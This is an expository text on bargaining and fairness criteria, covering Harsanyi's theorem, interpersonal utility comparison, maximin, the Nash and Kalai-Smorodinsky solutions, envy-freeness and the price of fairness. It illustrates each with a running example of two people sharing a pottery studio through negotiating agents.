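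### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that a group's score should be a weighted sum of individual payoffs. His theorem makes three assumptions. Each person chooses consistently between gambles, in the sense that their choices maximise an average payoff. The group's choices do the same. And if every person is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows, in the form given by Mongin (1994), that the group's score must be

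u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b

An even coin toss between T and R shows why. It gives Ana 7.5 and Ben 4 on average, so both would be indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome worth (7.5, 4). The group must therefore give the toss and the certain outcome the same score. It must also score the toss as the average of its scores for T and R. Summing payoffs meets both requirements, since T scores 15 and R scores 8, which average to 11.5, the same as 7.5 + 4. Maximin does not, because T and R each score 1, so the toss should also score 1, but the certain outcome scores 4.

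The theorem doesn't fix the weights aᵢ. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which everyone votes but some votes count for more. Setting the weights equal wouldn't settle the matter, because tripling Ben's payoffs has the same effect as giving him a weight of 3. Mongin (2010) gets a formula that treats everyone alike by adding the conditions that swapping people's positions makes no difference and that differences in utility can be compared across people. Harsanyi himself argues for equal weights on the grounds that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the group. Such a judge would maximise the plain average, but would first have to know how being Ana under plan T compares with being Ben under it.

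Another objection is that the numbers being added may not measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes this objection, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report Amartya Sen's criticism that the theorem has little to do with utilitarianism. Ana's 10 for plan N came from a choice between gambles. If she dislikes risk, she will take N over a good chance of T even if T would benefit her far more, so her score for N will be high partly because she is cautious.

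As Jake Nebel explains it, Broome thinks we compare people's benefits in the course of deciding whose benefit should count for more. On that view, someone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions and thinks N is the right plan has judged one of Ben's points to be worth between 4/3 and 2 of Ana's. That may well describe how people think, but it can't help anyone use the exchange rate to find out which plan is right.

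### What a rule is allowed to compare

Sen instead asked what information each rule needs. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) set out the resulting classification in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Each level of information corresponds to a set of rescalings that preserve it, and a rule that uses only that information must rank outcomes the same way after any of them. The table adds the case of a shared unit without a shared zero, which Harsanyi notes is enough for a sum.

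| What may be rescaled | What can be compared between people | Impartial rules that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's numbers separately, keeping their order | Nothing | None |
| Each person's unit and zero separately | Nothing | None |
| Each person's zero separately, with one unit for all | Gains and losses | Highest total |
| Everyone's numbers in the same way, keeping their order | Levels | Maximin, leximin |
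| Everyone's unit and zero in the same way | Levels, gains and losses | Highest total, maximin, leximin |

Leximin is maximin with a tie-breaker: if the worst-off people do equally well, it compares the next worst-off.

The "None" entries in the first two rows are a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. For example, suppose two outcomes are worth (2, 1) and (1, 2) to Ana and Ben. An impartial rule must rank them equally, since they differ only in who gets what. If we rescale Ana's numbers from x to 3x − 2 and Ben's from x to x/2 + 1, the second outcome is still (1, 2), but the first becomes (4, 1.5). If rescaling can't affect the ranking, (4, 1.5) is as good as (1, 2), and therefore as good as (2, 1). But both people do better at (4, 1.5) than at (2, 1), so the rule ignores an improvement for everyone.

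Sen stresses that the impossibility remains even if we can measure each person's strength of preference, but disappears if we can tell, even roughly, who is worse off. The Nash criterion avoids it differently, by measuring every plan relative to the no-deal outcome. This fixes the zero point on both principals' scales and rules out the kind of shift that produced the contradiction.

More information doesn't always allow a compromise. Blackorby and Bossert report that even when levels and differences are both comparable, a few further mild conditions leave groups of three or more with only leximin and rules that follow the total except in ties. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, likewise concludes that the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. A rule that gives some extra weight to people who have less, such as adding the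 square roots of their gains, also needs a meaningful zero. With no deal as the zero and equal points, N scores highest under that rule, at 5.16, compared with 4.90 for E and 4.74 for T.

Rough comparisons can be enough. In Sen's example, we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't match up everyone's feelings point by point. In the studio, if one of Ben's points is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 of Ana's, T has the highest total throughout that range. If the range is 1 to 3, T, N or E could have the highest total, but R is ruled out.

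### Four practical scales

Money is the most convenient scale because people already use it. An agent can ask what its principal would pay for each plan and add up the dollars. But someone who values each dollar less will offer more dollars for the same benefit. Suppose Ana would pay $10 per point and Ben, who is much richer, would pay $60. The plans are then worth $200, $340, $420 and $430, so the agents choose R, the plan with the lowest total in points. If Ana were the richer one, they would choose T. Robbins could rightly object that calling this a bias already compares Ana with Ben, but treating their dollars as equal compares them too.

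Another approach is to rescale each person's payoffs so that their worst plan scores 0 and their best scores 1. Ana's payoffs for the four plans run from 1 to 14 and Ben's from 1 to 7, so E totals 5/13 + 5/6 = 1.218 and N totals 9/13 + 3/6 = 1.192. T and R total 1 each. E now has the highest total.

This looks even-handed, since nobody's scale is longer than anyone else's. Sen objected in 1970 that other scales are just as symmetrical, for example one that sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes their scores add up to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to give everyone's payoffs the same variance, which measures how far they spread around their average. They argue that equal variance gives each person an "equal say", although most of their paper is about a parallel problem, comparing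 moral theories. In the studio, these methods amount to different weights for Ben:

| Scale | Score of N | Score of E | Ben's implied weight | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 1 | 1.192 | 1.218 | 2.17 | E |
| Worst 0, scores add up to 1 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 1.93 | N |
| Equal variance | 3.82 | 3.86 | 2.10 | E |

The outcome switches from N to E when Ben's weight exceeds 2, and all three methods give him a weight close to 2. The choice of method therefore determines whether Ana gets 10 or 6, which makes it a decision about fairness even if it looks technical.

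The 0-to-1 scale assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so it doesn't reflect the difference between Ana, who makes her living from pottery, and Ben, who just wants a hobby. Scaling to equal variance instead favours people with narrow tastes. Suppose there are a hundred plans. One person wants a single plan and doesn't care about the rest, while another likes fifty and dislikes fifty. After scaling, the gap between a good plan and a bad one is about five times as large for the first person.

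Both methods also depend on which options are counted. Without R, the 0-to-1 scale gives N 1.1 and E 1, so dropping a plan that wasn't going to win changes the choice from E to N. If "no deal" is counted as a fifth option, N and E tie on the 0-to-1 scale, and N wins under equal variance. When there are only two options, every method in the table gives each person the same gap between them, which turns the decision into a majority vote. With three people and three plans, majority votes can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. MacAskill and colleagues show that any such method can produce cycles if it rescales separately for each decision. They recommend scaling over all the decisions a person might face. Ben's hobby would then count for less than Ana's livelihood, but an agent would need to know a lot about each of them.

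A fourth option is to compare something observable, such as hours in the studio. Sen gives a reason not to rely on satisfaction alone: people who have long gone without may learn to want little, and a scale based on satisfaction will miss their deprivation. Comparing resources such as hours avoids this problem and is easy to check, but it ignores what people can do with those resources. If Ben has a bad back and needs twice as long to make a pot, an equal split of hours gives him half as many pots.

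### Exaggerating

When agents simply add up reported payoffs, Ben can gain by tripling all of his. The 0-to-1 scale and equal variance both prevent this by cancelling the multiplier, but smaller lies still work. If Ana says E is worth 5 to her when it is worth 6, E's total on the 0-to-1 scale drops to 1.141, below N's 1.192. N is then chosen, which is worth 10 to her. The same lie works under equal variance. Ben can get E chosen again by claiming that N is worth 3 to him when it is worth 4.

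The Nash criterion is also vulnerable to misreporting. If Ana reports values of 14, 3, 2 and 1 for the plans, the products are 14, 12, 12 and 7, and she gets T. Her most effective lie is to claim that compromises are hardly better than her worst plan.

Sen cites a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite about the same problem in voting. When three or more outcomes are possible, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences. Charging people for what they claim discourages exaggeration, but it again gives an advantage to people with more money.

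### Measuring how uneven a division is

Once the gains are on one scale, the simplest measure of unevenness is the *smallest share*, the fraction of the total that goes to whoever gets least. The *Gini coefficient*, best known as a measure of income inequality, uses the gaps between all pairs of people:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

xᵢ is person i's gain, x̄ is the average gain and n is the number of people. G is 0 when everyone gains the same amount. If one person gets all the gain, G is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two people. T's score of 0.433 is therefore close to the maximum, although the same score for a country's incomes would be far below the maximum of nearly 1.

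| Plan | Smallest share | Gini | Gini with Ben's payoffs tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6.7% | 0.433 | 0.324 |
| N | 28.6% | 0.214 | 0.045 |
| E | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| R | 12.5% | 0.375 | 0.455 |

For two people, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 minus the smallest share, so reporting both adds nothing. In larger groups, two sets of gains can match on one measure and differ on the other. Gains of (0, 6, 6) and (2, 2, 8) both have a Gini coefficient of 1/3, but the first leaves one person with nothing. Gains of (2, 2, 8) and (2, 5, 5) both have a smallest share of 1/6, but the second is much more even, with a Gini coefficient of 1/6. The smallest share doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how the other two people divide the rest.

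Neither measure shows how much there was to divide. A plan that gave Ana and Ben 1 point each would score as well as E, which gives them 6 each. The measures also don't show who came out ahead, so a market in which the same people lose every deal can have the same average score as one in which people take turns losing. Both measures also depend on the choice of unit. Tripling Ben's payoffs, as in the last column of the table, makes N the most even plan instead of E.

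## What the main fairness criteria require

The smallest share and the Gini coefficient evaluate a division after it is made. Ana's and Ben's agents also need a rule for choosing a plan, and the best-known rules lead to different plans. Economists usually defend such a rule by its *axioms*, general properties that it has and its rivals lack. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a bargaining rule can be used to predict what rational people will agree on, or to recommend an agreement as an arbitrator would. Fairness concerns the second use, and an axiom that makes sense for prediction may be a poor guide for an arbitrator.

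Let xᵢ be person i's gain over the no-deal outcome. Ana and Ben must pick one plan, except where an example allows a lottery.

### What anonymity and transfers rule out

*Anonymity* requires a rule to ignore who is who. If Ana and Ben traded places in every outcome, the rule's choice should change only by the same swap. Plan R, which gives Ana a gain of 1 and Ben a gain of 7, is then as good as a swapped plan that gives Ana 7 and Ben 1. Plan N gives both of them more than this swapped plan does, with 10 for Ana and 4 for Ben, so R is eliminated even though it is Pareto-optimal.

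*Fair Bargains* calls this kind of reasoning the Suppes-Sen principle and warns that it is of limited help to an arbitrator. In the studio example, it still leaves T, N and E to choose from.

Under the *transfer principle*, which economists also call the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving gain from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the two don't just trade places. In the bike sale, if a dollar is worth the same to both sides, $65 is the only price that such a transfer can't improve.

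In the studio, the principle ranks (11, 4) above T's (14, 1), but no plan offers (11, 4). Plan N offers (10, 4), so moving from T to N takes four points from Ana and gives Ben only three. Moving from N to E lowers the total by two more. The transfer principle doesn't cover transfers that lose points, and much of the difference between the criteria is in how large a loss they allow.

*Independence of scale* requires the choice to stay the same when one person's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number. Tripling Ben's payoffs changed the choice under the highest-total and maximin criteria, but not under the Nash criterion.

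### The highest total

The utilitarian criterion chooses the outcome that maximises the total, Σ xᵢ. In the studio example, that outcome is T, with 15 points. The criterion allows no reduction in the total, so Ben can have more only if he gains at least as much as Ana gives up.

Besides Harsanyi's theorem, the best argument for maximizing total points comes from repetition. Suppose that Ana and Ben face the same choice every year, and that a coin toss decides each time who is in Ana's position. Each averages 7.5 points a year if they always choose T, 7 if they always choose N, and 6 if they always choose E. Both would therefore agree to T in advance, and the yearly unfairness would roughly even out. The argument works for people who deal with each other often and have similar luck. It doesn't help Ben if he rents a studio only once, or if he is always the one who gets 1 point.

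The usual objection is that the total ignores distribution, so the transfer principle has no effect. Kıbrıs notes that the rule also ignores the no-deal outcome. A fifth plan worth (17, −1) would total 16 and beat T, even though Ben would be better off without a studio. An arbitrator can fix this by excluding any plan that leaves someone worse off than no deal, but a plan worth (17, 0.01) would still win.

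### Maximin and leximin

Maximin chooses the outcome that maximises the smallest xᵢ. It picks E, where the smaller gain is 6, compared with 4 under N and 1 under T or R.

People associate this criterion with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) summarises as giving priority to the least well off. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so using his principle to settle a single deal extends it well beyond his subject, but the moral idea carries over. Anyone who favours N over E has to justify to Ben why he should get less than 6 so that Ana, who would already have 6 under E, can have 10.

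There is also an argument from axioms. Kıbrıs presents a theorem of Ehud Kalai's from 1977 about the rule that gives everyone the largest possible equal gain. It is the only rule that satisfies these four conditions:

- There is no other outcome that would make everyone better off.
- When the available payoffs are symmetrical, everyone gets the same.
- Adding a constant to one person's payoffs everywhere, including the no-deal outcome, doesn't change the choice.
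- Nobody ever loses when new options become available (*strong monotonicity*).

The last condition is the distinctive one. If plan E is unavailable but Ana and Ben can draw lots, the best equal result is a coin toss between N and R, which gives each of them 5.5 points on average. Adding E raises both to 6. The theorem needs lotteries or some other way to fill the gaps between plans. Without them, maximin picks N when E is unavailable and E when it is available, so adding E lowers Ana's score by 4 points.

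Maximin alone can also be wasteful. In a group of three, it ranks gains of (4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 10) equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on up the list, so it ranks (4, 4, 10) higher. It also satisfies the transfer principle among people above the worst-off. For example, leximin counts a move from (1, 4, 10) to (1, 6, 8) as an improvement, while maximin ranks the two equally.

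The standard objection to both is that they accept any loss to help the worst-off person, even slightly. If there were a plan worth (100, 5.9), they would still choose E, which gives Ana 94 fewer points and Ben 0.1 more. Lotteries don't remove the problem, because the person who is hardest to benefit still limits what everyone else gets. Suppose Ana's favourite option is worth 100 to her and nothing to Ben, and Ben's favourite is worth 1 to him and nothing to Ana. Maximin would give Ana's option a probability of about 1%, so that each gets 0.99 on average.

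### The Nash criterion

The Nash criterion maximises the product of the gains, Π xᵢ. N ranks first with a product of 40, followed by E with 36, T with 14 and R with 7.

Nash (1950) derived the product from four conditions in *The Bargaining Problem*. The solution must be Pareto-optimal, give both people the same payoff if the available payoffs are symmetrical, and not depend on the scale used to measure either person's payoffs. The fourth condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, says that if people would choose an outcome from a set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

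Nash's proof is short, and the studio example can illustrate it. If Ana and Ben can draw lots, as Nash assumed, the highest product of their payoffs is 40.5. They reach it with a three-in-four chance of N and a one-in-four chance of E, which gives Ana 9 and Ben 4.5 on average.

1. Divide Ana's payoffs by 9 and Ben's by 4.5, which independence of scale permits. The lottery is now worth (1, 1).
2. Add up each plan's payoffs on the new scales. N and E each total 2, T totals 1.78 and R totals 1.67, so no plan or lottery exceeds 2.
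3. Imagine a larger set containing every pair of non-negative payoffs that adds up to 2 or less. This set is symmetrical, so the first two conditions require the choice (1, 1).
4. Remove the imaginary options. Since (1, 1) is still available, the fourth condition requires the same choice from the original set.

Any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore choose the highest product.

Bertsimas and colleagues describe the product as a comparison of percentages, in which a transfer is justified if it raises one person's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Moving from the lottery worth (9, 4.5) to N raises Ana's gain by 11% and lowers Ben's by 11%, while moving to E lowers Ana's by 33% and raises Ben's by 33%. Neither move is justified, because the percentage gained equals the percentage lost.

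When Ana and Ben can't draw lots, comparing percentage changes gives contradictory results. Moving from N to E raises Ben's gain by 50% and lowers Ana's by 40%, so it looks justified. But moving back raises Ana's gain by 67% and lowers Ben's by 33%, so that looks justified too. The product of their gains is higher at N, but Nash's theorem no longer justifies using the product because it assumes lotteries. The case for N over E is therefore weaker than the case for N over T, where the percentages favour N in both directions.

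A weighted version of the criterion, for people with unequal power or claims, raises each person's gain to an exponent before multiplying. If the exponents add up to 1, N wins when Ben's exponent is between about 0.20 and 0.56. T wins below that range. E wins above it until Ben's exponent passes about 0.92, after which R wins.

The main objection is that the product favors people who can more easily tolerate a failed deal. Kıbrıs uses the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it may charge while it joins. Both sides want the accession, but the country prefers a high tariff and the Union a low one. If both are neutral about risk, the criterion selects a rate halfway along the range. If the country becomes more risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the rate, the agreed rate falls to a third of the way along the range.

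The bike sale works the same way. If the buyer's payoff is the square root of the dollars gained, the Nash criterion gives the buyer $20 of the $60 instead of $30. That may well describe how a nervous buyer bargains, and Nash meant his theory to describe what rational bargainers should expect. It is harder to accept as a recommendation, since people often fear losing a deal because they are poor.

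### Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept three of Nash's conditions and replaced the fourth. Their solution looks at the most each person could gain from any acceptable outcome, aᵢ, and maximises the smallest fraction xᵢ/aᵢ. Ana's best plan gives her 14 and Ben's gives him 7, so the fractions are:

| Plan | Ana's fraction of her best | Ben's fraction of his best | Smaller fraction |
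|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| N | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| E | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| R | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

N wins again, by a clearer margin than under the Nash criterion. Both people should give up similar fractions of what they could have hoped for. Because fractions don't depend on the unit, the criterion works even if nobody knows how Ana's points compare with Ben's.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom is *individual monotonicity*. If new options appear and the other person's best possible gain stays the same, you shouldn't end up with less. The Nash criterion violates this. If Ana and Ben can draw lots but N isn't available, maximizing the product gives Ben 4.875 on average. Adding N lets Ben get more than before when Ana gets 10, and neither person's best possible gain changes, yet the Nash criterion now gives him an average of only 4.5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's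 solution raises his average from 4.33 to 4.5.

With more than two people, equalising the fractions can leave gains unused. Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) extended the solution to larger groups by applying leximin to the rescaled payoffs.

The drawback of monotonicity is that plans that aren't chosen can affect the result. If T is withdrawn, Ana's best plan is N, and her fraction under E rises from 0.43 to 0.60. E's smaller fraction is now 0.60 and N's is still 0.57, so the choice changes from N to E. Having T on the list therefore gained Ana 4 points, even though T would not have been chosen. Her agent would have a reason to keep proposing plans that are very good for her and barely acceptable to Ben.

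The solution can also conflict with anonymity if points are comparable. Suppose the options are worth (20, 1), (12, 3) and (4, 13). The smaller fractions are 0.08, 0.23 and 0.20, so the solution picks (12, 3). But swapping the names in (4, 13) gives (13, 4), which is better for both people. Fair Bargains likewise finds that the solution can violate the Suppes-Sen principle. This happens because the solution treats the two people's fractions evenly without accounting for how much each person stands to gain.

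### Proportional shares and envy

"Proportional" has several meanings here. The oldest is Aristotle's principle that people should receive goods in proportion to their claims, as shareholders receive profits. This is a good rule when the claims are clear. If Ana pays two thirds of the rent, she has some claim to two thirds of the hours. But in most deals between agents, the parties disagree about the claims themselves. Engineers also call the Nash criterion "proportional fairness".

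In the theory of fair division, *proportionality* means that each of n people gets at least 1/n of what they think everything is worth. The closest equivalent in the studio would be to guarantee each person half of their best payoff. That means at least 7 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben. Only N does this, and E leaves Ana one point short.

*Envy-freeness* requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. The four-plan table doesn't show whether a plan meets this requirement because it leaves out the payoff Ana would get from Ben's hours. The criterion applies only when people have separate bundles that they could, at least in principle, exchange.

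So suppose that Ana and Ben close the studio and divide a pottery wheel, a set of shelves and a box of glazes. Each spreads 10 points over the three items. Ana gives the wheel 6, the shelves 3 and the glazes 1. Ben gives the wheel 5, the shelves 1 and the glazes 4. Four of the eight possible divisions leave somebody with 1 point or nothing. The others are:

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's value | Ben's value | Total | Product |
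|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, shelves | Glazes | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 |
| Wheel | Shelves, glazes | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| Shelves | Wheel, glazes | 3 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| Shelves, glazes | Wheel | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

Only the second division is free of envy. Ana values her wheel at 6 and Ben's items at 4, and Ben values both bundles at 5. It is also the only proportional division, since the two tests are equivalent when there are two people and their values add up. The second division is also best under maximin, but the first is best under the highest-total and Nash criteria, even though Ben envies Ana in it because he values his glazes at 4 and her items at 6.

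The advantage of envy-freeness is that each person judges both bundles on their own scale, so nobody has to decide how Ana's points compare with Ben's, and each agent can check the result with its own principal. But it ignores differences in what people can do with the same goods. An equal split of the studio hours would be envy-free despite Ben's bad back, because swapping halves wouldn't help him.

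Exact envy-freeness may also be impossible. If the only item is a wheel that both principals want, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other.

### Why the Nash product suits goods that can't be split

Envy can be avoided if people can share items. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis et al., 2019) describes a solution that Hal Varian proposed in the 1970s. Everyone gets the same budget of pretend money, and prices are set so that when each person buys their favourite bundle within that budget, no item is left unsold or oversold. Nobody envies anyone, because each person could have bought anyone else's bundle but chose their own.

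If Ana and Ben each have $1 to spend on the pottery equipment, the prices are about 87 cents for the wheel, 43 cents for the shelves and 70 cents for the glazes. Ana buys the shelves and 65% of the wheel time, and Ben buys the glazes and the other 35%. By their own values, they get 6.9 and 5.75, and this division also gives the highest product of those two values. For divisible goods whose values add up, the equal-budget solution and the Nash criterion always select the same divisions.

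When items can't be split, Caragiannis and colleagues use a weaker test called *envy-freeness up to one good*. Ben may envy Ana, but the envy must disappear if one item is removed from her bundle. They prove that a division with the highest Nash product always passes this test and is also Pareto-optimal. If Ben still envied Ana no matter which item was removed, moving a well-chosen item from her to him would raise the product, so the product couldn't have been the highest. In the first division in the table, Ben's envy disappears when the wheel is removed, since he values the shelves at only 1.

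Taking turns to pick items also passes the test, but the result may not be Pareto-optimal. The theorem is impressive because getting both properties together is harder. Its guarantee is still only approximate. The Nash criterion selected a division that left Ben envious over an available envy-free one because the latter had a lower product.

Their paper also tests the criterion against the *maximin share*, which is the value a person could secure in a version of cut-and-choose by dividing the goods into n bundles, one for each person, and choosing last. The criterion guarantees everyone at least 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of this share, which is about 62% for two people and 50% for three. Ben can secure 5 by separating the wheel from the other items, so the 4 he gets is 80% of his share. In 1,281 real divisions from the fair-division website Spliddit, the criterion gave everyone their full share more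 than 95% of the time, and nobody got less than three quarters.

Spliddit adopted the Nash criterion in 2016, partly because its old algorithm produced odd results. When one user tried the demo with three people and five equally valued goods, the algorithm gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. This seems unfair, but it met the maximin share guarantee, because a person who divides the goods into three bundles and chooses last can be sure of getting only one good. The Nash criterion gives two people two goods each and the third person one.

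*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) proved that, among rules that maximise a score based on people's payoffs, only the Nash criterion always gives envy-freeness up to one good. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that this remains true even if the test lets people ignore 10 goods, or any other fixed number. The same is true of proportionality up to a fixed number of goods. Both results assume that the score rises continuously with each person's payoff.

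Suppose Ana and Ben divide 1,000 identical tokens, each worth 3 points to her and 1 point to him. Maximizing total points gives Ana all of them. Maximin gives her 250 and Ben 750, so that both get 750 points. Maximizing the product of their points gives each person 500 tokens. Since each person values all the tokens equally, avoiding envy requires a nearly equal split, and the first two rules fail this test even if 10 tokens are ignored. Of the three rules, only maximizing the product divides the tokens equally whatever they are worth to each person.

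This result strongly supports the Nash criterion, but only if one accepts that Ana and Ben should get equal numbers of tokens. If Ana really does benefit three times as much from each token, a supporter of maximin would say that Ben should get more of them to make up the difference.

A stricter version of the test requires the envy to disappear whichever item is removed from the envied bundle. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, show that the allocation with the highest product always passes this version when there are at most two possible values for a good, but can fail when there are three or more. The division of the pottery equipment fails because Ben would still envy Ana if the shelves were removed from her bundle instead of the wheel. He values her wheel at 5 and his own glazes at 4.

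### The price of fairness

Bertsimas and colleagues define the *price of fairness* as the share of the highest total that a group gives up by following a fairness criterion:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the criterion) / highest total

In the studio, the highest possible total is 15. N falls 1 point short of that, a loss of 6.7%, and E falls 3 points short, a loss of 20%. The bike sale involves no such loss, because the total gain is $60 however the two sides split it.

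Their main theorem limits how high the price can go in any problem of a certain kind. Everyone must have the same best possible payoff, for example because each person's payoffs have been rescaled to a maximum of 1, and the available payoffs must have no gaps, which is the case when people can draw lots. For n people, the price is then at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the Nash criterion, and
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness, which is leximin applied to the rescaled payoffs.

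| People | Nash criterion | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |

A small communication network shows how the worst case arises. Each of its two links can carry one unit of traffic. One user needs only the first link, another needs only the second, and a third needs both. The highest possible total is 2, which the network reaches by giving the third user nothing. Max-min fairness gives each user half a unit, for a total of 1.5, which is exactly the 25% below the maximum listed in the table. The Nash criterion gives the first two users 2/3 each and the third 1/3, for a total of 5/3, which is 16.7% below the maximum.

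For two people, both limits are low. As the group grows, they approach 100%, although the Nash criterion's limit rises more slowly. These are worst cases, and the typical loss may be much lower.

The studio's 20% price of fairness is above the 11.1% limit for two people because the studio doesn't meet that limit's conditions. Ana's best payoff is twice Ben's, and E is the maximin choice on the original scale, not the rescaled one. A second theorem by Bertsimas and colleagues covers unequal best payoffs. When one person's best payoff is twice the other's, the limits are about 38% for the Nash criterion and 33% for max-min fairness. With lotteries, both criteria choose average payoffs of (9, 4.5) in the studio, and the price of fairness is 10%. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) has since improved the limits for the Nash criterion for any number of people, and for max-min fairness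 when best payoffs differ.

Without lotteries, there is no useful limit on how much fairness can reduce total utility. Suppose two people can either give everything to one of them, who then gets a utility of 1, or share it and get 0.01 each. Both criteria require sharing, which reduces total utility by 98%. Agents that choose from a short list of contracts or timetables can easily face options like these, so it would be a mistake to assure their principals that fairness between two people reduces total utility by at most 11%.

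Calling it a "price" also assumes that the highest total was achievable. Bertsimas and colleagues mention flight-scheduling proposals that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays. Most have never been used. Airlines can veto them in practice, and some airlines would be worse off than under the existing arrangements. If Ben's agent would refuse T as unfair, the studio can choose only N, E or nothing, so the 15 points are not a sensible benchmark.

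### Where the criteria conflict

The choices in the studio are:

| Criterion | Score of T | Score of N | Score of E | Score of R | Choice | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 15 | 14 | 12 | 8 | T | 0% |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | E | 20% |
| Nash criterion | 14 | 40 | 36 | 7 | N | 6.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.07 | N | 6.7% |

All three winners are Pareto-optimal, so efficiency gives no reason to choose one over another. Calling T more efficient because its total is higher assumes that plans should be judged by their total, which is what Ana and Ben disagree about.

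The criteria barely conflict in the bike sale. If dollars measure both sides' gains, maximin, the Nash criterion and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution all choose $65, and maximising the total gain is consistent with that price. Nash pointed out that when people can exchange money and value each dollar the same, the solution maximises the total and splits the profit equally. The criteria can disagree when transferring gains between people reduces them, or when the two sides have different amounts at stake.

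Nor can better theory produce one rule with all the attractive properties. With lotteries available, the four rules compare like this:

| Rule | Independent of scale | Unaffected by losing unchosen options | Individually monotonic | Counts transfers as improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes | Only if they help the worst-off |
| Nash criterion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
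| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Nash's product is the only rule that satisfies his four conditions: Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of scale and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because it isn't monotonic, no rule can satisfy all four conditions and also be monotonic. Maximin is monotonic and independent of irrelevant alternatives, but it relies on comparing different people's points, which may not be possible.

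This lets each side argue in good faith for the rule that suits it. Ana's agent can defend T as the option with the highest total, and Ben's can defend E by maximin. Kıbrıs describes a 1986 model by Eric van Damme in which two bargainers each announce a rule. If the rules disagree, neither person can get more than their own rule would have given them, and both rules are applied again to the options that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both people to announce the Nash criterion. That makes it a natural rule for two agents with equal standing to agree on, but it doesn't show that N treats Ben fairly.

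## How outside options and commitments shift the split

With nothing to fall back on, Ana and Ben get plan N under the Nash criterion. Suppose Ana then finds a smaller studio she could rent alone, worth 9 to her. The four plans are worth the same to both of them as before, but the criterion multiplies their gains over the no-deal outcome, and Ana's gains have shrunk to 5 under T and 1 under N. The products are now 5 × 1 = 5 for T and 1 × 4 = 4 for N, so T wins and Ben's payoff falls from 4 to 1. If Ben has the alternative instead, and it is worth 3 to him, N scores 10 × 1 = 10 and E scores 6 × 3 = 18, so E wins and his payoff rises from 4 to 6.

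Neither of them has to use the alternative for it to have this effect. The table shows what the other criteria choose if they count gains from the no-deal outcome and exclude any plan that leaves someone worse off than no deal:

| Criterion | No alternatives | Ana can get 9 elsewhere | Ben can get 3 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | T | T | N |
| Maximin | E | T and N tie | E |
| Nash criterion | N | T | E |
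| Kalai-Smorodinsky | N | T | E |

Leximin breaks the tie in favour of T. The highest total changes only when T is ruled out for giving Ben less than the 3 he could get elsewhere.

When the parties can split the gain finely, the effect is gradual. Suppose the buyer in the bike sale could get another bike and come out $20 ahead. The deal then adds $40 to what the two would have had anyway, and the Nash criterion gives each of them half of that, which lowers the price from $65 to $55. Each dollar the buyer's alternative is worth lowers the price by 50 cents.

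### Should the no-deal outcome count?

The main reason to count an outside option is that nobody has to accept a deal. If Ana can get 9 alone and an arbitrator recommends E, she would lose 3 points by joining Ben, so she will refuse and Ben will get nothing. She may also have earned her outside option. If the small studio is worth 9 to her because she spent years building a kiln there, Ben has no obvious claim on those 9 points.

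Both reasons support giving Ana at least 9, but they don't show that she should get 14. N gives her 10, and she would accept it if it were the only offer. The arbitrator could use an alternative only to exclude plans that are worse than it, and then compare the original payoffs. N would then win under the Nash criterion in all three columns of the table. The choice shifts to T or E only if the arbitrator also measures gains from the alternative.

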